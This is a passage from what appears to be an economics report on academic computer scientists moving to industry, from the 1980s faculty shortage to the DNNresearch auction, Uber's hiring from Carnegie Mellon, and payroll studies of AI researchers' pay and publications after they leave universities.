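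The 1988 report from the Snowbird meeting, published in Communications of the ACM, opens "With the severe crisis in computing behind us". Doctorate figures support this. The National Academies' *Computing the Future* (1992) gives four counts of computer science doctorates for the 1980s. The counts differ by as many as 149 doctorates in 1988, perhaps partly because they define computer science differently, but in all four the number at least nearly doubled between 1984 and 1989. In the count that the report's committee preferred, universities awarded 231 doctorates in 1980, 264 in 1985, 365 in 1986 and 531 in 1989.

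Companies did not stop hiring. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the first jobs of new doctorates in computer science and engineering, leaving out those whose jobs were unknown:

| Year | Total | To industry | To universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 242 | 69 (29%) | 137 (57%) |
| 1985 | 412 | 145 (35%) | 191 (46%) |
| 1990 | 857 | 355 (41%) | 343 (40%) |
| 1995 | 776 | 375 (48%) | 285 (37%) |

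Industry's share rose throughout. Universities got about 40% of new doctorates in 1990 and just under 40% in 1979, when the crisis was at its worst. They got more than three times as many in 1990 as in 1979 only because the total had grown so much. In terms of the staffing example in the previous section, the number of graduates rose while the share who stay hardly changed. The question is therefore why the number of doctorates rose.

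The collapse of commercial AI is the weakest explanation for the end of the shortage. By Weinreb's account, Symbolics lost its advantage once ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough, and then a backlash came around 1988 against expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Symbolics' revenue rose until 1986 and then fell, and the company lost money from 1987 to 1989. By then the number of doctorates had been climbing for a couple of years. The graduates of 1986 had spent an average of 6.4 years in graduate study, so they had started around 1980, when Symbolics was just starting too. The department heads also declared their crisis over in the year of the backlash, too soon for it to have sent anyone back to a university. People who left failing companies didn't necessarily return to universities either. Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 to found a database company.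 The slump may have made AI specialists easier to hire for a few years, but the counts don't separate them from other computer scientists.

The NSF's awards for young professors can't explain much either. The Presidential Young Investigator programme named its first 200 winners in February 1984, and each could receive up to $100,000 a year for five years in federal and private money. Physics Today's *Presidential awards for young investigators in physics* says the aim was to keep outstanding new PhDs from being lured away by higher pay. But the NSF chose winners only after they had accepted a tenure-track post, and four years after the programme began, Elisabeth Carpenter's *PYIs Prosper, but Program Falls Short* reported that the awards therefore had little effect on career decisions. The programme was also small, with the NSF counting 1,256 winners between 1984 and 1989 across all of science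 and engineering. The money may have persuaded some winners to stay in universities longer, but it came too late to produce the doctorates of 1986.

The equipment programme is a more plausible explanation. The NSF started Coordinated Experimental Research in 1981 out of concern that departments weren't producing enough doctorates, partly because they lacked money for large experiments. Spending rose from $5.7 million in 1981 to $15.0 million in 1985, which was 39% of the NSF's computer science budget that year. The grants bought machines that several projects could share, and also helped departments recruit and keep professors and technicians. The programme was aimed at one of the main complaints in Curtis's survey. The timing also fits, because students who were halfway through their doctorates in 1982 would have finished around 1985 or 1986.

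Other things changed at the same time, though. The number of bachelor's degrees rose through the 1970s, and faster at the end of the decade, so more people could start a doctorate around 1980. Foreign students earned about 20% of computer science doctorates in the early 1970s and about 40% in the 1980s. Federal money for university computing research also grew, and much of it paid for research assistants. A difference-in-differences comparison of departments that won grants with similar ones that didn't could separate out the effect of the equipment. Only ten had won by 1982, so there were other departments to compare them with. The usual accounts rely on national totals, which can't separate the equipment's effect from the other changes.

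In a history written in the late 1990s, CRA credits a deal between government, companies and universities with easing the shortage. The 1980 Snowbird meeting had asked for better computers, support for doctoral students and more faculty posts. The NSF and companies paid for computers and students, and universities created the posts. Some companies funded only students who promised to pursue an academic career. CRA also says that companies worked together to limit their recruiting from universities. By its count, about 1,000 people a year were earning doctorates by 1990, four times as many as in 1980. This account may well be right, but CRA grew out of the board that organised the Snowbird meetings, so it is crediting its own plan.

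The shortage eased partly because departments turned students away. Wellesley made six faculty offers in 1982–83 before anyone accepted, and then restricted the computer science major to students with good enough grades. Berkeley at one point admitted only students with a perfect average. By 1994 American universities were awarding 42% fewer bachelor's degrees in the field than at the peak. Roberts attributes the fall almost entirely to these limits and to the reputation for being unwelcoming that followed. The National Academies' committee was less sure, and suggested that cheap personal computers had made the subject less of a novelty. If Roberts is right, part of the recovery came from having fewer students to teach rather than more people to teach them. The limits were also hard on the faculty who imposed them. Roberts found that they turned students against their teachers, and he left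 Wellesley for a research laboratory.

Universities also widened, and perhaps lowered, their requirements. In the summer of 1984 nearly 400 professors of mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects were retraining to teach computing, in courses that ran from two weeks to three years part time. At Southeast Missouri State University none of the 13 computing faculty had a doctorate in the subject. Nationally, the number of people with doctorates who taught or did research in university computing rose from 1,873 in 1977 to 5,131 in 1989. The share whose doctorate was in computing rose from 29% to 41%, so about half of the growth came from people whose doctorates were in other fields. About 70% of the additional people with computing doctorates worked at universities that trained doctoral students. At other universities, the share whose doctorate was in computing rose only from 23% to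 26%.

The undergraduate boom of the late 1970s probably supplied the extra doctoral students, and public money for equipment and assistantships probably kept more of them until they finished. Enrolment limits and professors from other fields kept departments going for the several years this took. Departments still hadn't caught up in 1989, when they would have needed nearly 1,200 more teachers to return to their 1977 ratio of bachelor's degrees to teachers. By 1992, some new graduates were complaining that academic jobs were scarce, at least at the leading universities, which roughly fits Freeman's cycle of shortage and glut.

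### How far the case applies today

Computer science lost professors and most of its new doctorates to industry for years and still ended up with more of both, so heavy hiring by companies doesn't have to end in lasting decline. But this is a single case in which several remedies and a student boom arrived together, so other shortages may not end the same way. It also shows only that the numbers of professors and new doctorates recovered. Nobody seems to have measured whether students whose professors were overworked in 1981 became worse researchers than those who came before or after them, which is the harm the seed-corn argument is about.

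Concern about a shortage returned in the 1990s, as the number of doctorates fell from 1,074 in 1990–91 to 894 in 1996–97 while companies recruited hard and undergraduate enrolment surged again. In *Seed Corn at the Millennium*, Zweben (1999) found only weak evidence of a second crisis in department surveys. More new doctorates were going to industry than to universities, and somewhat more professors were leaving, but the numbers were small. Zweben also found that, among new doctorates who took academic jobs, the share going to departments without a doctoral programme had fallen from about a third to around 10%, so the shortage was again worst where most undergraduates study.

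The 1980s are a poor guide to the present for three reasons, the clearest of which is the cost of equipment. The whole experimental research programme cost $54 million from 1981 to 1985, and by the late 1990s CRA thought that university computing facilities were much closer to those in industry than they had been in 1980. Today even a small model, such as Hugging Face's, can take hundreds of specialised chips, and leading laboratories work at a far larger scale. Funding university equipment, the remedy that best fits the timing of the recovery, is therefore the hardest to repeat, though governments are trying.

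The pay gap between universities and companies also seems wider now. In 1982, doubling one's salary by moving to a company was unusual enough to be worth mentioning. By Epoch AI's rough figures, most researchers at leading AI companies now earn about twenty times as much as a postdoc. Lighter teaching and money for conferences may have been enough to keep some professors in 1982, when pay ranked third among their reasons for leaving. They are unlikely to be enough now, at least for the people companies want most.

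Demand is also broader than it was around 1980. Companies could agree to restrain their hiring only when there were few enough of them, and CRA thought this had already become difficult by the late 1990s, when firms well outside the computer industry were hiring. AI companies now recruit economists and mathematicians as well, so departments that never had a shortage of this kind may get one. In the 1980s, professors retrained from neighbouring fields did much of the teaching, but universities will find it harder to retrain such professors if companies want them too.

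Universities are better off in one respect than they were in the late 1970s, when faculty numbers barely changed. They now have more assistant professors in computing than in 2020. But the recovery in the 1980s came from a growing number of doctoral students, and the number of new doctoral students in North American departments fell in 2025.

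## What companies gained by hiring academics

People who wrote about the hiring around 1980 said far more about what universities lost than about what companies gained. Three later cases have better records of the gains. Google bought a start-up from Geoffrey Hinton's Toronto laboratory in 2013, Facebook built an AI laboratory around a New York professor later that year, and Uber hired about 40 people from a Pittsburgh robotics centre in 2015. These cases made the news because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary hire is worth. A study of about a thousand American companies is a better guide, although it counts everyone with AI skills, including people who never worked at a university.

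### Google and the Toronto start-up

In October 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their program was a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Yann LeCun had developed this type of network in the 1990s to read handwriting. The three knew how to train a much bigger one, which Krizhevsky had done on two graphics cards made for video games.

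*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, then offered the three $12 million to join it in Beijing. Hinton turned this down. "We did not know how much we were worth," he said. After talking to lawyers, the three decided to auction their new company, DNNresearch. The account draws partly on documents from the sale.

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, auctioned their new company, DNNresearch. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft quit when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Google and Baidu kept bidding up to $43 million. At $44 million the three researchers stopped the auction, although bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.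 The final price was nearly four times Baidu's first offer, or almost $15 million per researcher.

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever gave up money to choose their employer, partly to get access to compute. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton about running models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". In *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), Hinton said he hoped to see what the group could do with very large-scale computation. This fits the idea that a company can offer less extra pay to make up for lost academic freedom if it gives researchers access to compute. Hinton also kept some of that freedom by splitting the year between university research and Google, while Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to the company, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*.

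The method reached the public quickly. On 23 May 2013, about ten weeks after news of the purchase, Google (2013) announced that people could search their own photos by what was in them, without labelling them first. Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, explains that Google's image search team built models similar to the Toronto group's, using software that Google already had for training large networks. On the team's own test, the new models had twice the average precision of the other approaches they had tried, so the right photos ranked much higher. Google then acquired the rights to the technology, and the team adapted it to run on the company's computers.

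Much of the remaining work was fitting the method to the product. The team drew up about 2,000 categories from the most popular labels on users' photos, then kept the 1,100 that the network recognised most reliably. They trained it on 5,000 images per category, compared with 1,000 in the competition. Rosenberg said that getting from the academic laboratory to launch took "just a little over six months".

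By Rosenberg's account, Google's staff had the method working before Google owned it. They had the absorptive capacity to copy the Toronto work because the company already employed people who trained large neural networks. In the summer of 2012, Google had reported that similar methods improved the accuracy of its speech recognition for American English by more than 20%, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Google And Embedded Vision* (2012). Some of Google's capacity also came from universities, since Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, was one of the two founders of the group that wrote its training software.

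Photo search is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared company can turn a university method into a product within months, but weaker evidence that the company had to hire the inventors to do so. The purchase settled who owned the technology and kept the three inventors away from Baidu and Microsoft. It also gave Google whatever they invented next, which was probably worth more than the photo search.

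The auction also raised the price of other AI researchers. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had always told employees that the company would stay independent. Metz and colleagues report that the bidding for the Toronto group persuaded him that it was time to sell. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, about 15 times the $44 million paid for the Toronto group.

### Facebook's laboratory

Facebook had also bid for DeepMind, offering the founders more than Google did, but it refused their conditions, which included a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology. It got its own laboratory by hiring LeCun, whose type of network had won in 2012. LeCun announced on 9 December 2013 that he would direct the laboratory and remain a part-time professor at New York University, where he would continue research and teaching (Drobnis, 2013, *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*).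 The company planned teams in New York, in London and at its California headquarters, so LeCun did not have to move across the country (*Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, 2013).

Facebook hired LeCun without buying a company, so there is no sale price from which to judge his value to it. The gain is also harder to date than Google's. LeCun's stated aim was "major advances in artificial intelligence" over the long term, and the laboratory did much of its work in the open. Its best-known product is PyTorch, free software that researchers in universities and companies now use to build neural networks. Meta, as Facebook is now called, also trained and released the OPT models there.

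It isn't clear how much of this Facebook owed to LeCun. A company with that much money could have hired another director, and the laboratory's staff did most of the work. But a well-known professor who still teaches can spot promising students early and attract colleagues who would hesitate to join a company with no research reputation. This gives companies reason to accept only part of a professor's time. People disagree about whether universities also gain from such joint appointments.

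### Uber and Carnegie Mellon

Google and Facebook each started by hiring a few famous researchers. Uber, the ride-hailing company, hired a large part of an existing engineering group, the National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The center, founded in the 1990s with money from NASA, turns robotics research into working machines for companies and government agencies. Carnegie Mellon had won a 2007 race for driverless cars run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In February 2015 Uber and the university announced that they would work together on self-driving cars, and Uber opened its own centre nearby.

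Over the next few months Uber hired many of the centre's staff, though reports of the number differ. Futurism's *Uber gutted Carnegie Mellon's top robotics lab to build self-driving cars* put it at about 50, and Popular Science's *Uber Powerful* at 40 or 50 of roughly 150 researchers. Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) gives the most detailed count, four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians, which adds up to the 40 that most reports give. The size of the centre is less certain. An interview in Motherboard has it at about 100 people rather than 150, so Uber took somewhere between a quarter and two-fifths of the staff.

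Uber's hires included Tony Stentz, who had directed the centre for nearly five years after 13 years as its associate director, and Drew Bagnell, an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon. Boris Sofman, a former student of Stentz who had founded a robotics company, told Popular Science that Uber had gone to the one place outside Google with "all of the right people" for the job.

Uber made quick progress at first. By late summer 2015, people in Pittsburgh had seen one of its test vehicles on the streets. In 2016 it put self-driving taxis on the road there, with engineers in the car. The centre's new director, Herman Herman, doubted that the technology was ready and thought the launch was partly marketing. He considered the first 80% of the problem easy and the last 20% "incredibly difficult", and believed nobody was close to a self-driving car that an ordinary person could buy.

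Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, lost time to a lawsuit from Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, and one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian. The whole industry also found that self-driving cars would take much longer and cost much more than expected. According to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020), the unit grew to about 1,200 people and was spending roughly $500 million a year, so hiring 40 people from academia had been a small part of the cost of trying to build a self-driving car.

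Investors still valued the unit highly in 2019. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020) records that Toyota and its supplier Denso invested $667 million and a SoftBank fund $333 million, which valued the unit at $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell it to Aurora, a self-driving start-up with about half as many employees. Uber got no cash from the deal, in which it invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake and an agreement that Aurora's vehicles would launch on Uber's network.

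Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) cites an estimate that the deal valued the unit at $4 billion. Uber and the unit's employees and investors received 40% of Aurora, which was worth about $10 billion after the deal, so the value of their share matches the estimate. If the estimate was calculated this way, it includes the $400 million that Uber invested in Aurora, and the unit itself was worth nearer $3.6 billion, half its value the year before.

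Hiring academics gave Uber a fast start, but the team never finished a product. A lack of skill probably wasn't the reason, because competitors with excellent engineers also missed their targets. Uber became unwilling to keep paying for the work, which its investors had been urging it to reconsider for months.

### What happened to the robotics centre

In the spring of 2015, a reporter for Popular Science found most of the robots at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre unattended in the middle of a weekday. TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center* quotes Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, telling the Wall Street Journal about "a tough period of three weeks". The effect on the centre's income lasted longer. Its projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The university projected $14 million for the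 next year and $17 million for the year after, still 37% below the old average.

Some of this fall might have happened anyway, because in 2015 the centre was finishing its entry for a DARPA competition for disaster-response robots, and that work would end with the competition. But the departures to Uber were probably the main cause, since they included scientists who were receiving funding to lead projects, and Higher Ed Dive reported a loss of more than $10 million in research funding.

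Staff numbers recovered faster than income, and by 2016 the centre had about 115 people. Herman told Motherboard that the damage depended on how many people had left each project. A ten-person team that lost two members carried on with little trouble, as many of the defence projects did. Projects that had lost 90% of their team were hard to continue, and the centre dropped two projects after delivering what it had promised.

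The National Robotics Engineering Center now has more than 150 robotics experts, about as many as the highest estimate of its staff before Uber arrived. A consulting firm's study for the centre's 25th year, reported by Technical.ly, found that more than half of the centre's former staff had stayed in the Pittsburgh region. Former staff had founded about 20 active companies. The centre had an interest in publicising these figures, but they fit the rest of the record. Uber's hiring hurt the centre for a few years but did not destroy it.

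In *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point*, Claire Le Goues (2015), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, criticised the New York Times for drawing general lessons from the case. The newspaper had acknowledged in its own article that the event was foreseeable and anomalous, since the centre's staff were already looking at jobs in the private sector. The centre also did applied work for outside clients, and only four of the 40 people who left were faculty. A department that lost 40 professors would find it much harder to recover.

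Instead of hiring Carnegie Mellon's researchers, Uber could have paid the university to do the research, as other companies did. General Motors had worked with Carnegie Mellon on autonomous vehicles since 2000, and told TribLIVE that the departures wouldn't affect its agreement, which was with the university and not with particular people. Uber had a similar arrangement with the University of Arizona, where it hired no college staff and joint research was under way within months. A year after Uber and Carnegie Mellon announced their partnership, they had not started any joint projects, although Uber did give the university $5.5 million.

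A research contract is cheaper than hiring and leaves the university's staff in place, but they still have other clients and students, and they usually want to publish. The people Uber hired could spend all their time on its car, and Uber asked them to sign agreements not to disclose their work. Sofman, a company founder, estimated that the average professor spends half the working week on grant proposals. That guess is probably too high for most professors, but even a smaller share would mean that a company gets much more research out of the same person.

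### AI hiring in a thousand companies

These cases can't show whether hiring made a company grow, because Google and Facebook were already rich and growing fast, and nobody knows how they would have done without Hinton or LeCun. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) compares companies that hired many AI workers with similar companies that hired few.

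They needed a way to identify AI workers. Using 180 million job advertisements, they calculated how often an advertisement that asked for a given skill also asked for AI or one of its main branches. The result was 90% for TensorFlow, a program for building neural networks, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched 535 million career profiles for the highest-scoring skills and calculated the share of each company's employees who had them. The measure counts new graduates, former professors and people who learned AI on the job, without distinguishing between them.

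In their main comparison, Babina and colleagues looked at how much the share of AI workers rose at 1,052 publicly traded American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, and how much each company grew. A company whose AI share rose one standard deviation more than another's had 19.5% more growth in sales over the eight years, or about 2% a year. (Standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ from the average.) It also had 18.1% more growth in employment and 22.3% more in market value.

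The gains went to companies that were already fairly large. The table divides the companies into thirds by number of employees in 2010 and shows, for each third, the extra growth that accompanied the same increase in AI workers.

| Size in 2010 | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

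The smallest third of companies showed no clear gain or loss. Babina and colleagues think this is because large companies collect more data, which AI needs. Another possible reason is that a small company may hire only one or two AI specialists, who then have no team to work with.

Companies that were larger and had more cash in 2010 increased their AI hiring more, so some of the link between AI hiring and growth may arise because successful companies can afford more AI workers. However, after allowing for such differences, Babina and colleagues found that companies that hired more AI workers had not been growing faster beforehand. Their sales pulled ahead only two to three years after the hiring. Hiring between 2010 and 2015 was also associated with faster growth between 2015 and 2020.

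Their strongest test uses the universities that companies had recruited from before 2010. For example, one insurer may always have hired graduates from a university that is strong in AI research, while a similar insurer hired from one that is not. When companies everywhere started to want AI workers after 2012, the first insurer could hire them more easily. Neither had chosen its university for its AI research, so if the first insurer then grew faster, AI hiring is a plausible cause. Economists call these earlier recruiting ties an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the hiring but should have no other effect on growth.

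The test supported the main result. Companies with ties to universities strong in AI increased their AI hiring more, and the part of the increase linked to those ties predicted faster growth. The ties were not associated with faster growth before 2010, and the universities' overall ranking and general strength in computer science didn't explain the result. A tie to a strong AI university could help a company in other ways, such as through research contracts or advice from professors, so some doubt remains. Still, AI hiring probably caused at least part of the growth.

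Companies outside the technology sector seem to have gained from the training at certain universities, even though most of these companies never hired a famous professor. Because the study's test relies on the supply of graduates, it can't show what a professor adds beyond a new graduate. The study also ends in 2018, before companies could buy access to powerful language models. That access may have reduced the need for AI staff at companies that only want to use the technology.

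The growth came from new products. Companies that hired more AI workers registered more trademarks and product patents, but their sales per worker did not rise. Babina and colleagues warn that a company can't expect to grow an extra 2% a year just by adding AI staff, because developing products takes other spending too. Uber is an extreme example of this.

### How fast the gain comes and how it is lost

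William Whittaker, who directed another of Carnegie Mellon's robotics centres, told Popular Science of trained roboticists, "It takes a guy like me 10 years to make them." Uber assembled its team in about four months. It could have started from the papers the university's researchers had been publishing on driverless cars for years, but it would have needed people who knew which parts of them mattered. It couldn't easily have trained its own staff either, because it had few people who could teach them.

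Because Uber hired a group, its recruits also arrived with capable colleagues. They had already worked together and knew who was good at what. Google needed this less because it had its own neural network group, and hiring the three Toronto researchers may have saved it only months on photo search. Companies probably gain the most time from hiring academics when they want to enter a field where they have nobody and they hire enough people at once.

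A company can therefore have a working research team within months, but income from its work takes longer. The lag of two to three years that Babina and colleagues found applies to companies that mostly used AI in an existing business. Uber was trying to invent a new kind of vehicle and had not succeeded after nearly six years.

Companies can lose the researchers they hire. Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI, less than three years after Google bought his startup, DNNresearch. Google kept its photo search, which other engineers could maintain, and what his colleagues had learned, but it lost his later ideas to a new competitor. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google had to rush out its own chatbot. His departure alone doesn't explain that, since Google still had far more researchers than OpenAI. But if companies pay top researchers mainly for their judgment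 about what to try next, they lose that judgment when the researchers leave.

Uber lost Bagnell in the same way. Bagnell left to co-found Aurora, which later bought Uber's unit, so some of the people Uber had hired in 2015 may have ended up working for their former colleague. Uber had spent years on a car that wasn't finished, and much of what it had gained was its engineers' knowledge, which it could not have kept without continuing to pay them. LeCun, by contrast, stayed at Facebook for about twelve years and left at the end of 2025 to found a start-up. By then the laboratory had hundreds of other researchers, and PyTorch no longer depended on any one of them.

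Hiring from a university rarely leads to a lawsuit, which is an advantage over hiring from a competitor. Waymo, for example, sued Uber, accusing it of using trade secrets that an engineer had taken from Google. Professors and students have usually published most of what they know, or are free to, and a university is less likely than a rival to sue over the rest. Hiring academics is therefore a relatively safe way to gain knowledge quickly, which may be one reason companies paid so much for them.

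Companies can also waste the capability they buy. In late 2013 Google acquired eight robotics companies, which immediately stopped discussing their research. One of them, the Japanese start-up SCHAFT, had built a humanoid robot that dominated the first phase of the DARPA competition that Carnegie Mellon's centre also entered. Google withdrew the robot in early 2014, and a year and a half later Popular Science reported that nobody outside the company had seen it since.

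## Career records: who leaves, for what pay, and what they publish afterwards

Hinton, LeCun and the Uber team are only a few dozen people, most of whom newspapers wrote about. Two of the studies from the first section follow far more researchers, including many whose departures from universities were never reported. Akcigit and colleagues used American payroll records from 2001 to 2021 to follow 42,000 AI researchers, and Miserocchi and colleagues used online career profiles up to 2023 to follow 150,000 computer scientists. Both groups found that researchers publish far less after they join a company, although part of the fall may have other causes.

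### Matching papers to payrolls

Research papers give their authors' names and institutions but not their pay. The US Census Bureau has a database of quarterly earnings that covers more than 95% of private-sector jobs. Matching authors to their earnings is hard because papers don't give home addresses or dates of birth, and about 16% of the authors in the publication records have only an initial for a first or last name.

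Akcigit and colleagues tried to identify each paper's authors by searching for people with the same name who lived within 50 miles of the institution listed on the paper. This often produced several candidates, so they found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers and kept the candidate who had been on its payroll within two years of the paper's publication. This method identified 63% of authors, and at least one author on 81% of the papers. The success rate hardly changed over the period, so the missing authors probably don't explain the trends. Some doctoral students are missing because their stipends don't count as wages.

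The definitions affect the results. An AI researcher is anyone who has published more papers in AI or a neighbouring subject, such as computer vision or data science, than in any other field, even if they have published only one. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks. A student who published one AI paper and then spent fifteen years as a programmer therefore counts as an AI researcher in industry.

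Industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but this probably overstates how far research itself has moved. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

Universities also gained AI researchers. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 3,800 in higher education at the start of the period and 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. By the same counts, the share of scientists in all fields who worked in industry rose from about 43% to 58%, compared with 48% to 65% for AI. Much of the shift therefore seems common to science as a whole, and AI differs more from other fields in what companies pay.

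### The pay gap

The table gives annual pay in 2015 dollars. The "top 1%" rows show the pay of someone who earns more than 99% of the group, so the highest earners make more than this.

| Group | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Universities, 2001 | Universities, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| AI researchers, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |
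| All scientists, top 1% | $835,100 | $1.25 million | $398,900 | $528,600 |

Among the top 1% of earners, the pay gap between industry and universities in AI grew roughly fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the same gap for all scientists grew by about two-thirds. The best-paid AI researchers in industry earned less than the best-paid scientists in industry overall in 2001, but far more by 2021. Most of the increase came in the 2010s, after the Toronto group won the ImageNet competition and Google and others began expanding their AI teams.

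The average pay of AI researchers in universities, by contrast, fell 22% after inflation, although it rose from $73,000 to $87,000 in ordinary dollars. Akcigit and colleagues think this was mainly because the growing field brought in more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less. The figure therefore does not mean that AI professors took a 22% pay cut. Average pay for university scientists in all fields fell by less than 1%.

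The gap at the top also doesn't measure how much more a professor would earn by moving, because it compares different people. The person earning $1.94 million may never have worked at a university, and most professors who moved to a company would earn much less.

Payroll records omit some income for both company and university researchers. They include shares once an employee fully owns them and stock options once the employee uses them, but not unused options or any later rise in the value of the shares. If an employee receives shares worth $200,000 and sells them two years later for $1 million, the records include only the $200,000. Money from selling a start-up, such as the $44 million that Google paid for DNNresearch, would usually be missing too. The records omit less of university researchers' income, mainly consulting fees, so the true income gap at the top is probably wider than $1.5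 million.

Stock may matter even more now. According to The News International, Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said in September 2026 that the things drawing professors away included compute, data and the prospect of AI companies selling shares to the public. Pay has risen too. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, mention a reported Meta offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years. That is more than twenty times the 2021 figure for the top 1%, even after inflation, but one extreme offer is weak evidence of what other researchers earn.

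### Who leaves and where they go

Around 2010, about 2.2% of AI researchers in universities left each year for a main job outside higher education. By 2021 the rate was 3.4%. Most of those who leave are young. The rate for people under 40 rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, while the rate for those aged 40 and over rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. At 6.6% a year, about half of a group would leave within ten years, compared with just over a third at 4.4%.

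Most of the AI researchers who left US universities must have been junior staff or students. Applying the 3.4% rate to the 12,000 AI researchers in universities gives about 400 leavers a year, whereas Gofman and Jin counted only 211 departing professors in fifteen years, or about 14 a year. The two counts define AI differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Universities are therefore mainly losing people who might have become professors.

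About 70% of those who left universities for industry stayed there for the following five years. The others presumably went back to a university or dropped out of American payroll records.

After 2017, researchers under 40 moved increasingly to "incumbents", which Akcigit and colleagues define as companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of these moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other companies stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues point out that Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Models of this kind improve with more data and compute, which large companies have. This is a plausible explanation for the shift, but the timing is the only evidence for it. Some of the increase may also come from the definition. Google was founded in 1998, so it would have become an incumbent in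 about 2018, and people going there as before would then have been counted as moving to an incumbent.

The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37 over the two decades, while in universities it stayed at 42. Between the first decade of the data and the second, the share of industry's AI researchers born in the United States fell from 51% to 45%, as the shares born in China and India rose. The number of American-born researchers in industry still grew by about 4,300. Women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in universities but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

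Some academics work for companies without leaving their universities. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, 9.9% also had a job outside higher education from 2001 to 2016, and 11.5% did from 2017 to 2021. The income from these jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6% of the group's earnings, while both figures hardly changed for scientists in general. The records don't include consulting fees, so the true share with outside work is higher, but it isn't clear how much higher or whether it grew faster.

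### What leavers publish

Akcigit and colleagues studied researchers' work after a move the same way they studied pay, by comparing people who left universities for industry with people who moved between universities. Their difference-in-differences estimates cover moves made between 2004 and 2018 and compare people of the same age and field in the same year. They counted people as leavers only if they stayed out of academia for at least four years.

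The comparison leaves out the year just before each move because someone looking for a job may already be doing less research, which would make the baseline too low. The two groups' output had moved in parallel in the earlier years.

Three years after the move, the leavers published about 65% fewer papers than they would have if their output had followed the university movers' trend. The gap grew from 25% in the year of the move to 49% the next year and 59% the year after. Some of the early papers were probably university work still going through review. Over the same three years, the leavers' patents rose by 530%.

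The patent figure is so large because academics hardly patent at all. The table applies the estimates to 100 leavers.

| In one year | Before the move | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 209 | about 74 |
| Patents | 6 | about 38 |
| People with at least one paper | 65 | about 35 |
| People with at least one patent | 4 | about 10 |

The group publishes about 135 fewer papers a year and gains about 32 patents. Even after the increase, nine in ten of the researchers who left have no patent in a given year. The patent estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a doubling to an eighteenfold rise. The rise may reflect the employer as much as the researcher, because companies pay lawyers to file patents on work that a university group would have left unpatented.

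The leavers' earnings rose by 63% more than those of the people who changed universities. For scientists in all fields, the corresponding gain was 23%. The 63% gain only brought the leavers roughly level with the university movers, because before the move the leavers had earned about 37% less, on average. This is further evidence that the typical leaver was a junior researcher, who left for a good salary rather than the millions at the top of the pay table.

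### Where new doctorates go

Miserocchi and colleagues followed people from an earlier point in their careers. They searched a professional networking site for everyone who had published a paper at any of 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023. Of nearly 900,000 authors, they found about 150,000 whose profiles listed a degree and at least one job. Just over half of these had a doctorate, and about 45% had lived or worked in the United States.

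Among those with doctorates, 26% of the 2005 graduates were on the tenure track three years after graduating, compared with 15% of the 2020 graduates. Over the same period, the share working at one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. The staffing example in the section on economic theory uses the two tenure-track shares.

The big firms therefore took fewer people than the tenure track lost. The share working anywhere in industry rose by 14 points, from 39% to 53%, but 8 of those points were at other companies. The fall in the tenure-track share does not prove that companies lured people away from faculty jobs, since it would also fall if the number of graduates grew faster than the number of posts. However, the shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 leading departments, who would have had the best chance of a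 faculty job, which suggests that a shortage of posts was not the only cause.

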